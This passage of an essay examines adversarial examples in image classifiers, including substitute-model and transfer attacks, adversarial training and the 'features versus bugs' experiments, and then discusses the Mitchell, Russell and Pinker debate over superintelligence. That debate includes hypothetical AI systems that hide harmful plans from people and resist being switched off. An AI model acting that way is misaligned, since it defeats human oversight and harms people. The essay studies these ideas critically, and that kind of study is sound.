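In his list, Goodfellow blames excess linearity, as he and his colleagues had in 2014, though a headline about "deep flaws" may lead readers to suspect depth itself. To illustrate his explanation, he took an adversarial perturbation, multiplied it by factors from −10 to +10, added each version to a photograph of a car, and plotted the network's logits, the raw scores that it computes before converting them to percentages. Far from the original photograph, the logits rose and fell in straight lines, as the linear account predicts.

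This explanation is a good answer to anyone who thinks the errors are unfathomable, because it traces them to a design choice that engineers could in principle change. It is less effective against Chollet and Mitchell. If the network had something like a concept of a car, its score for "car" ought to fall as the picture stopped resembling any car. Linearity might be a mathematical description of the same fact that "lacking a concept" describes in psychological terms.

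### Rare in nature, common everywhere else

Goodfellow agrees that adversarial examples are very unlikely to occur naturally, but he also says that they do not sit in small pockets and that networks misclassify most arbitrary points in the space of inputs. One network his team tested labelled roughly 70% of random noise samples as horses, with high confidence. Adversarial examples can be common in the input space and still rare in nature because photographs occupy so little of that space that a camera almost never produces a picture the network badly misreads in this way.

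Goodfellow pointed out in the 2018 lecture that an attacker who has found one mistake can send the same input over and over. If a spam filter lets through only one spam message in a million, a spammer who finds that message can send it a million times, and the filter will be wrong every time.

Lipton was also less worried because an attacker needs the network's weights to calculate the panda's perturbation. A spammer can see which messages Google's filter lets through, he wrote, but is unlikely to get hold of the filter itself. Goodfellow listed this argument as a myth, because attackers can train their own model, make adversarial examples for it, and use them on a system whose internals they have never seen. In the lecture he described an improved version, in which the attacker sends inputs to the target, records its answers and trains the substitute to copy them, and Lipton's spammer already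 has the access this requires.

Attackers who have several substitute networks can also fool a target without seeing its answers. Goodfellow's lecture includes an experiment in which researchers built images to mislead four networks at once and then tried them on a fifth. The fifth network got between 0% and 6% of the images right, depending on which one the researchers had held back.

The defenders who called the problem rare had the weaker case on whether anyone should rely on such a system. Rarity matters less to the argument over understanding. The critics' best examples, such as the parking sign covered in stickers or the elephant in the living room, don't depend on anyone calculating pixels. That makes them harder to dismiss on the grounds that a concept only has to work on things that actually occur, or that people's concepts also break down in contrived situations.

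### Training the weakness away

Goodfellow's optimism in his 2015 list rests mainly on adversarial training. He reported that it lowered a network's error rate even on unaltered test images, and that it had improved the best known result on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Although headlines had singled out deep learning for its flaws, he considered it the best candidate for repair, because with adversarial training it resisted attack better than any other technique his team had studied.

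He also wrote that averaging the answers of several models had not helped, and neither had averaging several glimpses of the same image, adding noise during training, or weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small. He rejected the idea that a system should merely detect doctored inputs and refuse to process them, because a spammer would still benefit if the filter declined to judge a message. He argued that engineers should aim for the right answer, which they know is possible because people are not confused by these images. This is an odd argument for a defender of neural networks to make, since it treats the gap between people and machines as a reason for hope.

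Goodfellow ended the list by calling adversarial examples "a recalcitrant problem". He thought that overcoming them could improve security and give learning algorithms "a more accurate understanding of the tasks they solve". That phrase implies that the algorithms already had some understanding, which Garrido-Merchán and Blanco would deny, but that it was inaccurate, which is roughly the critics' complaint. Mitchell attributes networks' vulnerability to their lack of understanding, whereas Goodfellow hoped that work on the vulnerability would improve their understanding.

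Adversarial training might not repair the flaw. The 2014 notes already raised the question of whether it just moves the adversarial examples somewhere else. On a slide headed "Disappointing outcome" in his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow says he had hoped that something simple would solve the problem and also help on inputs that are hard to test. Instead, the best defences came from training directly against the particular attack that researchers measured. One celebrated digit-recognition network resisted attacks that limited how far any single pixel could change, but failed against attacks that limited the total change instead. The gain in ordinary accuracy had mostly vanished as well. Of the two defended networks he compared, the better one made up for its lost accuracy on clean images only if about 7.1% of its inputs were attacks.

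He closed with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but had learned to read the answer from the questioner's body language. He said adversarial examples show that algorithms "often get the right answer for the wrong reason", and that studying them could help researchers make algorithms that actually understand their tasks. The comparison also suggests why repair is hard. If a trainer had hidden the questioner's face and kept rewarding correct answers, Hans might have learned to add, but he might also have found another cue, such as the murmur of the audience. Likewise, a network trained against one attack might learn the task or just find another cue, and researchers couldn't tell which from a better score on that attack.

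Goertzel (2015), an advocate of building artificial general intelligence, took a position between the two camps. Much like the critics, he hypothesized that both kinds of fooling image stem from limits in what deep networks represent internally. He expected the same limits to cause trouble if engineers used the networks as parts of a larger, more general system. But he thought engineers could repair this shortage of understanding with new kinds of deep learning. These would form internal states that match an "image grammar", which breaks a scene into objects and the objects into parts, much as grammar breaks up a sentence.

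### The quarrel over Marcus's paper

Marcus published his ten criticisms in January 2018, and replies came within days, mostly on Twitter. Thomas Dietterich, a senior machine-learning researcher, called the article disappointing. He complained that Marcus hardly mentioned some achievements of deep learning, such as translation, and played down others, in a tweet reproduced in The Next Web's *That's not how any of this works* (2018). Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) quotes his more substantial point, that deep learning "learns representations as well as mappings". For example, a translation network reads the source sentence, represents it in memory, then generates a new sentence. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, wrote that Dietterich was "exactly right".

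Dietterich's point is a real objection to Chollet's description, a few months earlier, of a network as a mere mapping from inputs to answers. A network that stores something about a whole sentence before translating it does more than look up answers. But the doctored panda is evidence that a network's representation can be poor, since a change that no person can see makes the final layers treat the picture as a different animal. Dietterich's evidence was that networks translated better than earlier methods had, but that is a measure of average performance, which fooling images had shown to be a poor guide to what a network has learned.

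None of the replies that Synced and The Next Web quote addresses fooling images. Marcus had featured fooling images prominently, writing that "no healthy human being would ever mistake a turtle for a rifle". The Next Web quoted this line and agreed with it, but answered that nobody was seriously presenting deep learning as the way to build a machine that thinks like a person. Lipton had said much the same three years earlier.

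LeCun also suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, and said that the number of valuable recommendations Marcus had ever made was "exactly zero". Supervised learning means learning from examples with the correct answers attached, as AlexNet did, but a deep network can learn in other ways too. If the errors come from the labels, the layers may not be the cause. Training a network only to tell 1,000 labels apart doesn't push it to learn anything about pandas beyond what separates them from the other 999.

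The proposal to use unsupervised learning is probably the most promising reply, because it includes both an account of what classifiers lack and a way to supply it within deep learning. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in data without labels, and one way to use it is to build a generative model. Such a model learns what pictures of each kind look like and can then choose the label that best accounts for a new picture. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesized that classifiers fail because they never learn which pictures are probable, which suggests that a generative model should resist attack. Goodfellow had tried one by 2015 and listed it among the remedies that failed, but one attempt with the generative models of the time doesn't settle the matter.

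Marcus later complained that people had misread him. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, published in Nautilus, he says that he doesn't hate deep learning, used it at his own company and expects to use it again. He calls it "a terrific tool" for some problems, particularly perceptual classification such as recognising syllables and objects, "but also not a panacea". Object recognition is an odd example to choose, because it is the task in which fooling images cause errors. Marcus must mean that networks classify objects well on the whole but still don't know what the objects are, a view Lipton could have accepted.

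LeCun and Bengio had been calling for a change of method well before Marcus's paper. Cho (2015) reports in *Brief Summary of the Panel Discussion at DL Workshop @ICML 2015*, written from memory and a few scribbles, that at a panel in July 2015 Bengio wanted more work on unsupervised learning and LeCun agreed. According to the same summary, LeCun also wanted networks to reason with knowledge and to plan. In a Quora answer, *What Is Deep Learning And Where Is It Headed?*, Bengio called unsupervised learning "crucial" and added that "we do not do it right yet". Neither was talking about fooling images either time, but they would have had less reason to press for a different kind of learning if they had thought that existing networks already understood pictures.

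Geoffrey Hinton, the third of the field's best-known founders, figured in the dispute mainly as someone whose support was worth claiming. In September 2017 Marcus tweeted that deep learning was not enough, that researchers needed to start over, and that Hinton had confirmed what Marcus had been saying for two decades. This was Marcus's reading, and Hinton could want to replace a method without agreeing with Marcus about why it fails. Synced reports that a month later, at a conference in Montreal, Hinton, LeCun and Bengio all agreed that deep learning research was no longer on the fast track.

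Of the three, Bengio came closest to answering the question the images raise. Although he was a leading defender of deep learning, his 2019 explanation of why people still see the lion in a doctored picture described what the networks were missing.

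## The view that networks learn real but unhuman concepts

In 2019 a group at MIT argued that the changes made to a fooling image often do bear on its label. They said the changes add a pattern that is associated with the wrong label in ordinary photographs, and that networks use this pattern but people don't. Nearly everyone else in the dispute had assumed the changes were unrelated to the label, including Bengio when he explained why people still see the lion in a doctored picture.

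People who hold this view agree with the critics that networks do not see as people do, and with the defenders that networks learn patterns that hold for new photographs. But they reject the second step of the critics' argument because, judging by the data, the misleading change is relevant to the label. Their view also gives the defenders less reason to expect a simple repair, since the errors come partly from networks doing what their training rewards.

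### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. With two labels, y is +1 for one (say panda) and −1 for the other (gibbon). A feature is useful if, on average over ordinary pictures, its sign tends to agree with the label:

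E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if this still holds after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful by the first formula but fails the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dark patches around the eyes score an average of 0.8 toward the right label, and an attacker's permitted changes can lower that score by at most 0.1. The score stays at 0.7 or above, so the patches are robust. A fine texture in the fur scores 0.3, but the attacker can lower it by 0.5, to −0.2, so the texture helps on ordinary photographs but points toward the wrong label under attack.

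Standard training rewards only accuracy on ordinary photographs, so a network will use the texture as well as the patches. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature".

### Training on the wrong labels

None of this shows that real photographs contain useful non-robust features. To find out, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment.

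1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, including birds, cats and deer.
2. For each training picture they chose a new class and altered the picture slightly, in a hundred small steps, to make the network give that class as its answer. Spread evenly, the permitted change comes to about 0.009 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. They relabelled the altered picture as the new class. A bird altered towards "cat" now had the label "cat", although anyone looking at it would still see a bird.
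4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and no others.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

In one version they picked the new class at random for each picture. In the other they used a fixed rule, by which every class turned into the next one on the list, so that all birds became "cats" and all deer became "dogs". They repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet labels into nine kinds of animal. The new networks got these shares of the ordinary test photographs right:

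| What the network trained on | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% is surprising because guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10%, and the labels in the fixed version did not match what the pictures showed. Every picture labelled "cat" showed a bird, so a network that learned from what people see in those pictures would call every new bird a cat and score close to zero. The only other thing the "cat" pictures had in common was the perturbation. If the perturbation had been just a quirk of the first network, the second might have learned to link it with the word "cat", but that would not have helped it recognise real cats in unaltered photographs. It could do that only if some of the pattern in the perturbations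 also occurs in those photographs, so the perturbations contained real information about cats.

The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret than the CIFAR-10 ones. Of the 203 original labels in the nine groups, 118 are dogs, so a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58% if each label supplied equally many test pictures. That makes 64.4% look much less impressive. But the fixed rule had given the label "dog" to some other animal, so nothing in the training set obviously pushed the network towards that answer.

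In a companion experiment, the team tried to remove the fragile features. For each training picture, they altered an unrelated picture until an adversarially trained network responded to it much as it did to the original, then gave the altered picture the original's label. The new set contained mainly the patterns that this robust network used. A network trained on it in the ordinary way classified 85.4% of normal test photographs correctly, and 48.2% under a mild attack. An ordinary network scored 95.25% on normal photographs and 4.49% under the same attack.

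Since only the data had changed, this is evidence against blaming fragility entirely on the network's design, as the near-linearity account tends to do. But changing the data only partly fixed the problem, because full adversarial training gave higher accuracy under that attack, at 82.48%.

The view also explains transfer, which was hard for Marcus to explain. If photographs contain useful but fragile patterns, networks trained separately will tend to find the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the pictures with fixed new labels. The types that learned most from those pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

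### Bugs as well

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments it had invited from other researchers, along with replies. The overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), reports no failed attempts to repeat the experiments. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, each reproduced the relabelling experiment.

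Goh worried that robust features might be leaking into the perturbations. For example, a feature might be +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and an attacker might be able to shift it by only 0.1. Among pictures randomly relabelled "cat", half show cats and half show dogs, so after the attack they score 1.1 and −0.9, an average of 0.1. Among pictures relabelled "dog", the average is −0.1. A network could learn from this small difference that a positive score means "cat", even though no fragile feature is involved. With fixed labels, the feature would mislead the network, because every "cat" picture shows a dog and scores −0.9, so the network would learn that a negative score means "cat".

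Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this with ten features that he could prove were robust. A simple classifier using only these features scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs after training on the random version, and 6.81%, below chance, after training on the fixed version. The higher scores in the random version are therefore less trustworthy, and the case for useful non-robust features depends mostly on the fixed version.

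Eric Wallace's comment on the MIT experiment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), bears on whether the patterns networks learn are unhuman. Wallace trained a network on unaltered pictures that were all mislabelled, and it still did well on ordinary ones. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains how this could happen. An imperfect network might call green pictures frogs, and a new network trained on its mistakes will then learn the link between green and frogs, which is often right. So a network can learn something true from labels that look absurd, and the useful pattern may be one that anybody can see, such as a green background. In the MIT experiment, the tiny size of the perturbations is what points to unhuman patterns.

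The most important reply is Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He looked for adversarial examples with no useful pattern in them. The usual method changes a picture x step by step to lower the loss of the target network f for the wrong label t. Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same task and lowered a combined loss:

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The first term pulls the target network f towards the wrong label t, and the second keeps the ten other networks, f₁ to f₁₀, on the correct label y. Any pattern that networks in general associate with t would raise the second term, so the method favours changes that mislead only f.

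With a limit on how far any single pixel value could change, Nakkiran's new examples fooled the target network 98.6% of the time. A freshly trained network gave the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for examples made by the usual method. When Nakkiran relabelled the new examples by the fixed rule and trained a network on them, it got only 2.5% of ordinary test photographs right. It gave 75.9% of them the next class on the list, calling birds cats, for example. The network had therefore learned from what people see in the images, as one would expect if the perturbations contained no information about cats.

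Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns for a network to learn. The pictures were all black or all white with slight noise, and 10% had the wrong label. A simple rule separates black from white even if an attacker can change every pixel by 0.9. Yet a network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 pictures, including mislabelled ones, changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. The network was robust if Nakkiran stopped the training after one pass through the data, so the fragility came from forcing it to fit the wrong labels.

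In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, and a footnote in their paper cites Nakkiran's examples as ones that do not exploit non-robust features. They still claim that the usual attacks exploit patterns that help on new photographs, and that fixing bugs will not remove adversarial examples as long as networks use such patterns. Nakkiran's own results support the first claim. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with the usual attack, the new network got 23.7% of ordinary photographs right, well above chance.

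They also say that networks in the fixed version learn the hidden pattern better than the visible, misleading one. Nakkiran's figures are mixed. In the same run, the network gave the misleading answer on 40.4% of the photographs and the right one on 23.7%. When he instead limited the total change to a picture, the network gave the right answer more often, 33.2% to 27.3%. So the visible content can still dominate, depending on the attack.

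Nobody has worked out how much of networks' fragility comes from useful patterns and how much from bugs. The perturbation that made a network classify a panda as a gibbon came from a single step along the gradient, which is closer to the usual method than to Nakkiran's, so it probably contained a pattern associated with gibbons. That is a guess, because the relabelling experiments used other networks and pictures.

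### Human concepts packed too tightly

Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there is still no widely accepted explanation of adversarial examples, and propose one that would make the patterns less strange. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap normally does little harm because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 80 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05, and the attacker activates each by 0.1, the target receives 80 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.4 (invented figures), though each feature contributes only 0.005.

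In small artificial networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units, more overlap between features (superposition) generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a real image network, attacked images activated about 351 features in the last block of layers, compared with 126 for clean images. The researchers had to estimate these features with a second network, and they could not change the amount of superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed.

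They explain the relabelling result by proposing that attacks trigger mixtures of useful circuits, so a new network can learn something from them, but they did not test this directly. If they are right, a network could have perfectly human features for ears and fur and still be easy to fool, because the features interfere with each other. The panda would then be weak evidence about whether the network's concepts were unhuman.

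### Signal, noise and lens flares

Even if the patterns predict the label, they may not be properties of cats or pandas. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), by the University of Houston philosopher Cameron Buckner, connects this question with a puzzle from Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald anyone has found is both green and grue, so why do we expect emeralds found after that date to be green rather than blue? W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped us to notice some similarities because noticing them helped our ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this gives us a practical reason to trust our categories but doesn't show that no others work as well. A network might have found some of these other categories.

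Buckner's best example is bird plumage. Many animals have an extra type of colour-detecting cell and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks dull to us. The contrasts are real, and a biologist who ignored them might fail to understand a mating display. Buckner speculates that something similar explains why AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. The program may respond to complex patterns, spread along the whole protein chain, that people cannot grasp.

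But Buckner also warns against assuming that every predictive pattern is a real feature of the world. It could be an artefact, a third possibility between signal and noise. You can work out where the sun was from a lens flare in a photograph, but the flare's shape depends largely on the lens. Buckner used to cycle through a German forest where sunlight flickering between the trees reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged patch in his vision. In those months the aura predicted the forest perfectly, but it was not a feature of the forest.

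What counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose. Buckner gives the example of a *Star Trek* film whose director wanted the lens flares in the picture, so for its audience they are part of the scene.

Science therefore needs a theory of the artefacts that deep networks produce. Buckner suggests that researchers start by sorting the useful but fragile features into types and tracing which design choices produce each type. They should also check whether very different methods find the same feature, and whether acting on that feature changes anything else in the world. Drugs that stopped Buckner's aura, for example, would have changed nothing in the forest.

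Useful non-robust features are still difficult to sort. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, describes two types that both fit the MIT group's definition. One combines many weak, fragile clues into a single useful one. The other is an ordinary robust feature contaminated with a fragile, useless one, as if someone judged pandas by their eye patches plus the brightness of one corner of the picture. Scientists might want to keep the combined clues, but they have no use for the contaminated feature, since the eye patches alone work better. Goh notes that nobody has a concise definition that separates the two types, although the fixed-label experiment does separate them in practice. This works because an attacker would flip only the useless part of a contaminated feature, and the new network would learn nothing helpful from it.

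Several types of network learned from the fragile features in CIFAR-10, which partly supports the claim that those features are real. But the networks were all image classifiers trained on the same collection of photographs. A stricter test is to change a feature and see whether the object changes too. Adding a cat pattern to a picture of a bird changes the network's answer but not the bird. The cues people use also fail this test, since gluing pointed ears on a dog does not make it a cat. Buckner himself thinks the test may be too strict for some sciences.

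He also treats "non-robust" as meaning "incomprehensible to humans", and the definitions do not support that. They say only that certain permitted changes can reverse the feature. Researchers permit changes that people hardly notice, which makes it likely that the feature is hard to see, but it could also be a faint visible tint that people never bother to use. (Buckner cites experiments in which people shared or could predict some of the networks' errors, which is another reason to be careful with the word "unhuman".)

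### Prediction and understanding

Timo Freiesleben, a philosopher at the University of Tübingen, accepts that networks learn both human and unhuman concepts. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben 2023) gives a concept two essential roles. It applies to some things and not to others, and having it enables someone to do certain tasks. A human concept is one that at least one person uses and can communicate about. The typical texture of a sweater, which separates sweaters from shoes well, could be a concept that networks use and people do not. Freiesleben suspects that, for prediction alone, there are far more useful unhuman concepts than human ones.

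He still thinks the panda reveals a fault. Even if the network classifies its texture as very gibbon-like, its shape is clearly a panda's, and shape should count for more than texture. So networks often fail to learn which features matter most. They also fail to learn which features are causes. In one study, a loan model changed its decision when the applicant bought a bird. People with more pets may be more likely to repay, but buying a pet does not make anyone more creditworthy.

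The complaint about causes applies better to the loan example than to the panda. Every visible feature in a photograph of an animal, including its shape, is an effect of the animal, so a person who identifies a panda by its ears and fur isn't using causes either. But people know that these features are effects, and someone who learned that a prankster had painted the panda would stop relying on the colour of its fur. Ordinary training also gives a network little reason to treat shape as more important than texture, because the two nearly always agree in ordinary photographs. Marcus's networks were in a similar position, since the even numbers they were trained on fitted two rules equally well.

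Whether a network that relies on patterns we can't see understands anything depends partly on what we mean by understanding. The best argument that it does is a comparison with birds. Nobody would say that a bird misunderstands plumage because it uses contrasts that we can't see, so it would be odd to deny understanding to a network because its evidence is invisible to us. The network's patterns hold for new cases, which is the test we apply to our own ideas. A learner can also have only part of a concept. Freiesleben gives the example of a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones, and who has learned part of the concept of addition. A network that recognises ordinary cats but makes mistakes on doctored ones might likewise have part of the concept of a cat, though the concept's boundary would be in a strange place.

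Clever Hans, the horse from Goodfellow's lecture, is the best reply. His questioner's body language was a real cue that predicted the right answer, and the people around him didn't notice it. The MIT experiment established nothing more than this about the perturbations. Yet nobody thinks Hans understood arithmetic. He didn't know how the cue related to numbers, and he would have failed if the questioner hadn't known the answer. Freiesleben reports a similar proposal by another philosopher, F. J. Boge, that networks develop stand-ins for concepts. A stand-in functions like a concept in certain contexts but lacks its meaning and its relations to other concepts.

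The reply seems stronger to me on whether networks understand cats than on whether they understand pictures. Hans understood when his questioner wanted him to stop, and a classifier may similarly have a good grasp of which patterns go with which labels in a collection of photographs. But it shows no sign of connecting the cat pattern with animals, purring or mice. The relabelling experiment could not have revealed such a connection, because it only let the network choose among ten labels. Freiesleben expects networks that generate pictures or text to be better candidates for having concepts, since producing something takes a richer set of concepts than classifying it.

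## The critics' case against fears of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect far ahead of the best human minds in nearly every field, including social skills. He and the computer scientist Stuart Russell fear that people might one day build one, give it a badly chosen goal and be unable to stop it. This can sound absurd to someone who thinks that today's networks don't know what a panda is. Mitchell turned that reaction into two separate arguments, though people often treat them as one. Her 2018 newspaper article is about how limited machines are, and her 2019 newspaper article is about how sensible a truly capable machine would have to be.

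### Too stupid, and already in charge

In her 2018 article, Mitchell blames networks' errors on their lack of understanding. She therefore argues that the most dangerous thing about AI is that we will trust these systems too much and give them too much autonomy without fully knowing their limitations. She quotes the AI researcher Pedro Domingos, who wrote in 2015 that people worry about computers getting too smart, when the real problem is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". Her examples of the danger are an airport security system that confuses a traveller's face with a criminal's and a self-driving car that misses a pedestrian in unusual light.

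Fooling images support this warning. Mitchell told Harris (2021), in *Existential risk from AI*, that she would be more impressed by AI if its failures were more like ours, because she would then know better when to trust it. People have had a long time to adapt to human error. We know that tired drivers are dangerous, for example, and we have rules about it. But nobody could tell by looking at the doctored panda that the network would misclassify it, and the network's good test scores would have made its owner more confident.

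The warning is much weaker as a reason not to fear superintelligence. Domingos contrasts "too smart" with "too stupid", but one program can be both. Mitchell's own article mentions programs that play a video game at a superhuman level but fail when the background colour changes. The scenario that Bostrom and Russell describe also includes handing machines too much autonomy, so someone could consistently worry about both stupid machines and superintelligent ones.

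The argument is also about existing systems, so a critic who wants to draw a conclusion about future ones has to add that the lack of understanding will last. In 2018 Mitchell was certain that forecasts of imminent human-level AI would fail, including one by Shane Legg of Google's DeepMind, who expected it in the mid-2020s. Fooling images can't show how long the lack of understanding will last. The weakness that Szegedy and colleagues found in the networks of 2013 is evidence about later systems only if engineers still build them in a similar way and the weakness has survived.

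Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, makes a different argument about future systems. Newport, a computer scientist and writer, argues that nobody knows how to create a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible, and that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough. He dismisses the hope that the models will program better versions of themselves as an idea futurists have been peddling since the 1960s. This is at least the right sort of argument, because it concerns where current methods can lead. But it is a forecast about research, and such forecasts have a mixed record. Chollet's 2017 account of what networks could never do gave little reason to expect the results he reported in 2024.

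Russell shares much of the critics' low opinion of current methods. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a recorded debate, he said that deep learning systems "in a real sense don't know things" and can't, for example, read a book and use it to design a radio telescope. He expected the field to stall unless it brought back older ideas about reasoning and knowledge. He thought superintelligence would arrive later than most experts expected, though probably within the century.

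Russell was worried anyway, for a reason he gives in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a 2019 magazine article adapted from his book *Human Compatible*. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he points out, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. The right time to start depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the danger arrives. So even a critic who is right about today's networks also has to argue either that superintelligence is impossible or that there will be enough time to prepare once it looks close.

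### A machine clever enough to know better

Russell gives the example of a superintelligent climate control system. Its makers tell it to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, and it decides that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero. In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, Mitchell replies that nobody could build a machine that was so intelligent and so foolish at once.

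Her reason is that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system. Emotions, desires and a sense of self are hard to separate from the rest, and even our supposed defects, such as irrational biases, may be part of what makes us generally intelligent social beings. A machine with general intelligence would therefore develop its goals together with its other abilities, by living in human society, and nobody would simply "insert" them. Common sense, values and social judgment would restrain it in pursuing those goals, because she thinks general intelligence cannot exist without them. (She also thinks that such a machine is many decades away, if not centuries.)

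Mitchell suspects that people who fear superintelligence imagine a mind with human breadth that keeps all the advantages of a calculator. She cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not". Our neurons carry out elaborate calculations all the time, but we can't use those calculations to add up a grocery bill. A thinking machine might likewise have no access to the fast circuits it runs on. She admits she can't prove that general intelligence and human limitations are inseparable.

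The overtrust argument gets weaker as machines improve, while the common-sense argument implies that machines become safer as they become more general. The two are compatible, but neither covers the possibility of a system with a wide range of dangerous abilities and no common sense about people. Mitchell's 2018 article describes programs that combine great skill with no common sense, though only in narrow tasks. In 2019 she denied that a machine with general intelligence could lack common sense in this way. The disagreement is about systems between these two cases, and her later description of AI as "jagged" makes the gap look wider. If a system can win a gold medal in mathematics but stumble over a word problem about five small kiwis, machines can have some abilities without others that accompany them in people.

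Fooling images are further evidence that at least one skill can come without the humanlike understanding that accompanies it in people. The early image networks rivalled people at naming objects without sharing people's concepts of them. This doesn't refute Mitchell's 2019 argument, which was about general intelligence and not labelling photographs, but it doesn't support her argument either. A critic who uses the panda to show that machines can be skilled without understanding has to explain why they should gain understanding later.

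### "None of its concern"

Russell's magazine article responds to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose argument is close to Mitchell's. Brooks thinks that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing for people. Russell replies that the program might understand those problems. If the best plan for reaching its goals harms people, the harm must involve something that people value but left out of the goals. The machine can know about the harm, but, Russell writes, "by definition, the machine will not recognize those problems as problematic".

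A made-up version of the climate example shows the distinction. Suppose the machine scores each plan by how close it brings carbon dioxide to 280 parts per million:

score = −|C − 280|

Replacing coal and oil would bring C to 310, which scores −30. Getting rid of everyone would bring it to 280, which scores 0. The machine can predict with complete accuracy that people would hate the second plan and still choose it, because hatred isn't in the formula. Its knowledge of people affects only its predictions of C. If it predicts that people would sabotage the plan and leave C at 400, the score falls to −120, and replacing coal and oil becomes the better choice. Common sense about people therefore restrains the machine only while they can stop it, and it also gives the machine a reason to hide its plan from them.

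Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Russell gives the example that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. He adds that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve its goal, whatever that is, while it is off.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, Russell's opponent in the 2020 debate, accepts that what you want and how you get it are logically separate questions, but still thinks the scenarios are silly. He argues that a system can pursue goals without protecting itself, since his phone doesn't resist when he lets its battery run down, and a bee dies for its colony. He also says that a machine that pursued one goal regardless of everything else would be "self-evidently unintelligent", and that no sane engineer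 would build it. Engineers design for several goals at once, he argues, which is why a car has brakes and a muffler as well as an engine.

Russell answered that one could define intelligence to include behaving as we would wish, but the definition wouldn't tell anyone how to build such a machine. He also called the number of goals a red herring. Any list of goals adds up to a single ranking of possible futures, and people will always leave something off the list. He said that no list of human values includes the colour of the sky, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

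He also claimed that a machine will tend to push whatever people left out of its goal to an extreme. For example, a planner might divide 100 units of money between hospitals (h), transport (t) and parks (p), with diminishing returns on each. If its makers list all three, it maximises √h + √t + √p and gives each about 33. If they forget parks, it maximises √h + √t, gives 50 each to hospitals and transport, and leaves parks with nothing. The score doesn't penalise parks, but every unit spent on them would lower it by taking money from hospitals or transport.

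Pinker answered that engineers test things before putting them in charge. Russell replied that Intel tested the arithmetic of its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed an error. Fooling images support Russell's point because they also reveal errors that ordinary testing missed.

Russell has shown that a powerful machine with a fixed, incomplete goal could know what people want and harm them anyway. He hasn't shown that advanced AI must have that design, and Mitchell's objection is that general intelligence wouldn't work that way. Russell himself wants engineers to replace the design, which he calls the standard model, with machines that know they are uncertain about what people want. He also told Pinker that he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us, since we would probably get early warnings and restrict further development.

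### Whether upbringing brings concern

Mitchell rejects the orthogonality thesis. She told Harris that people become intelligent by growing up in a culture, and that a machine would have to do the same, absorbing values of its own along the way as children do.

Harris, who worries about existential risk himself, offered a subtler version of Russell's argument. He suggested that the danger might come from plans whose harm nobody noticed in advance, much as King Midas wished for gold without thinking of his family. Mitchell said she hadn't seen that subtlety in Russell, but called it a good counterargument. She gave the example of Bitcoin, whose brilliant creators wanted privacy and freedom and may not have foreseen the environmental damage from mining. But she saw this as a reason to worry about giving autonomy to machines that are "not intelligent at all".

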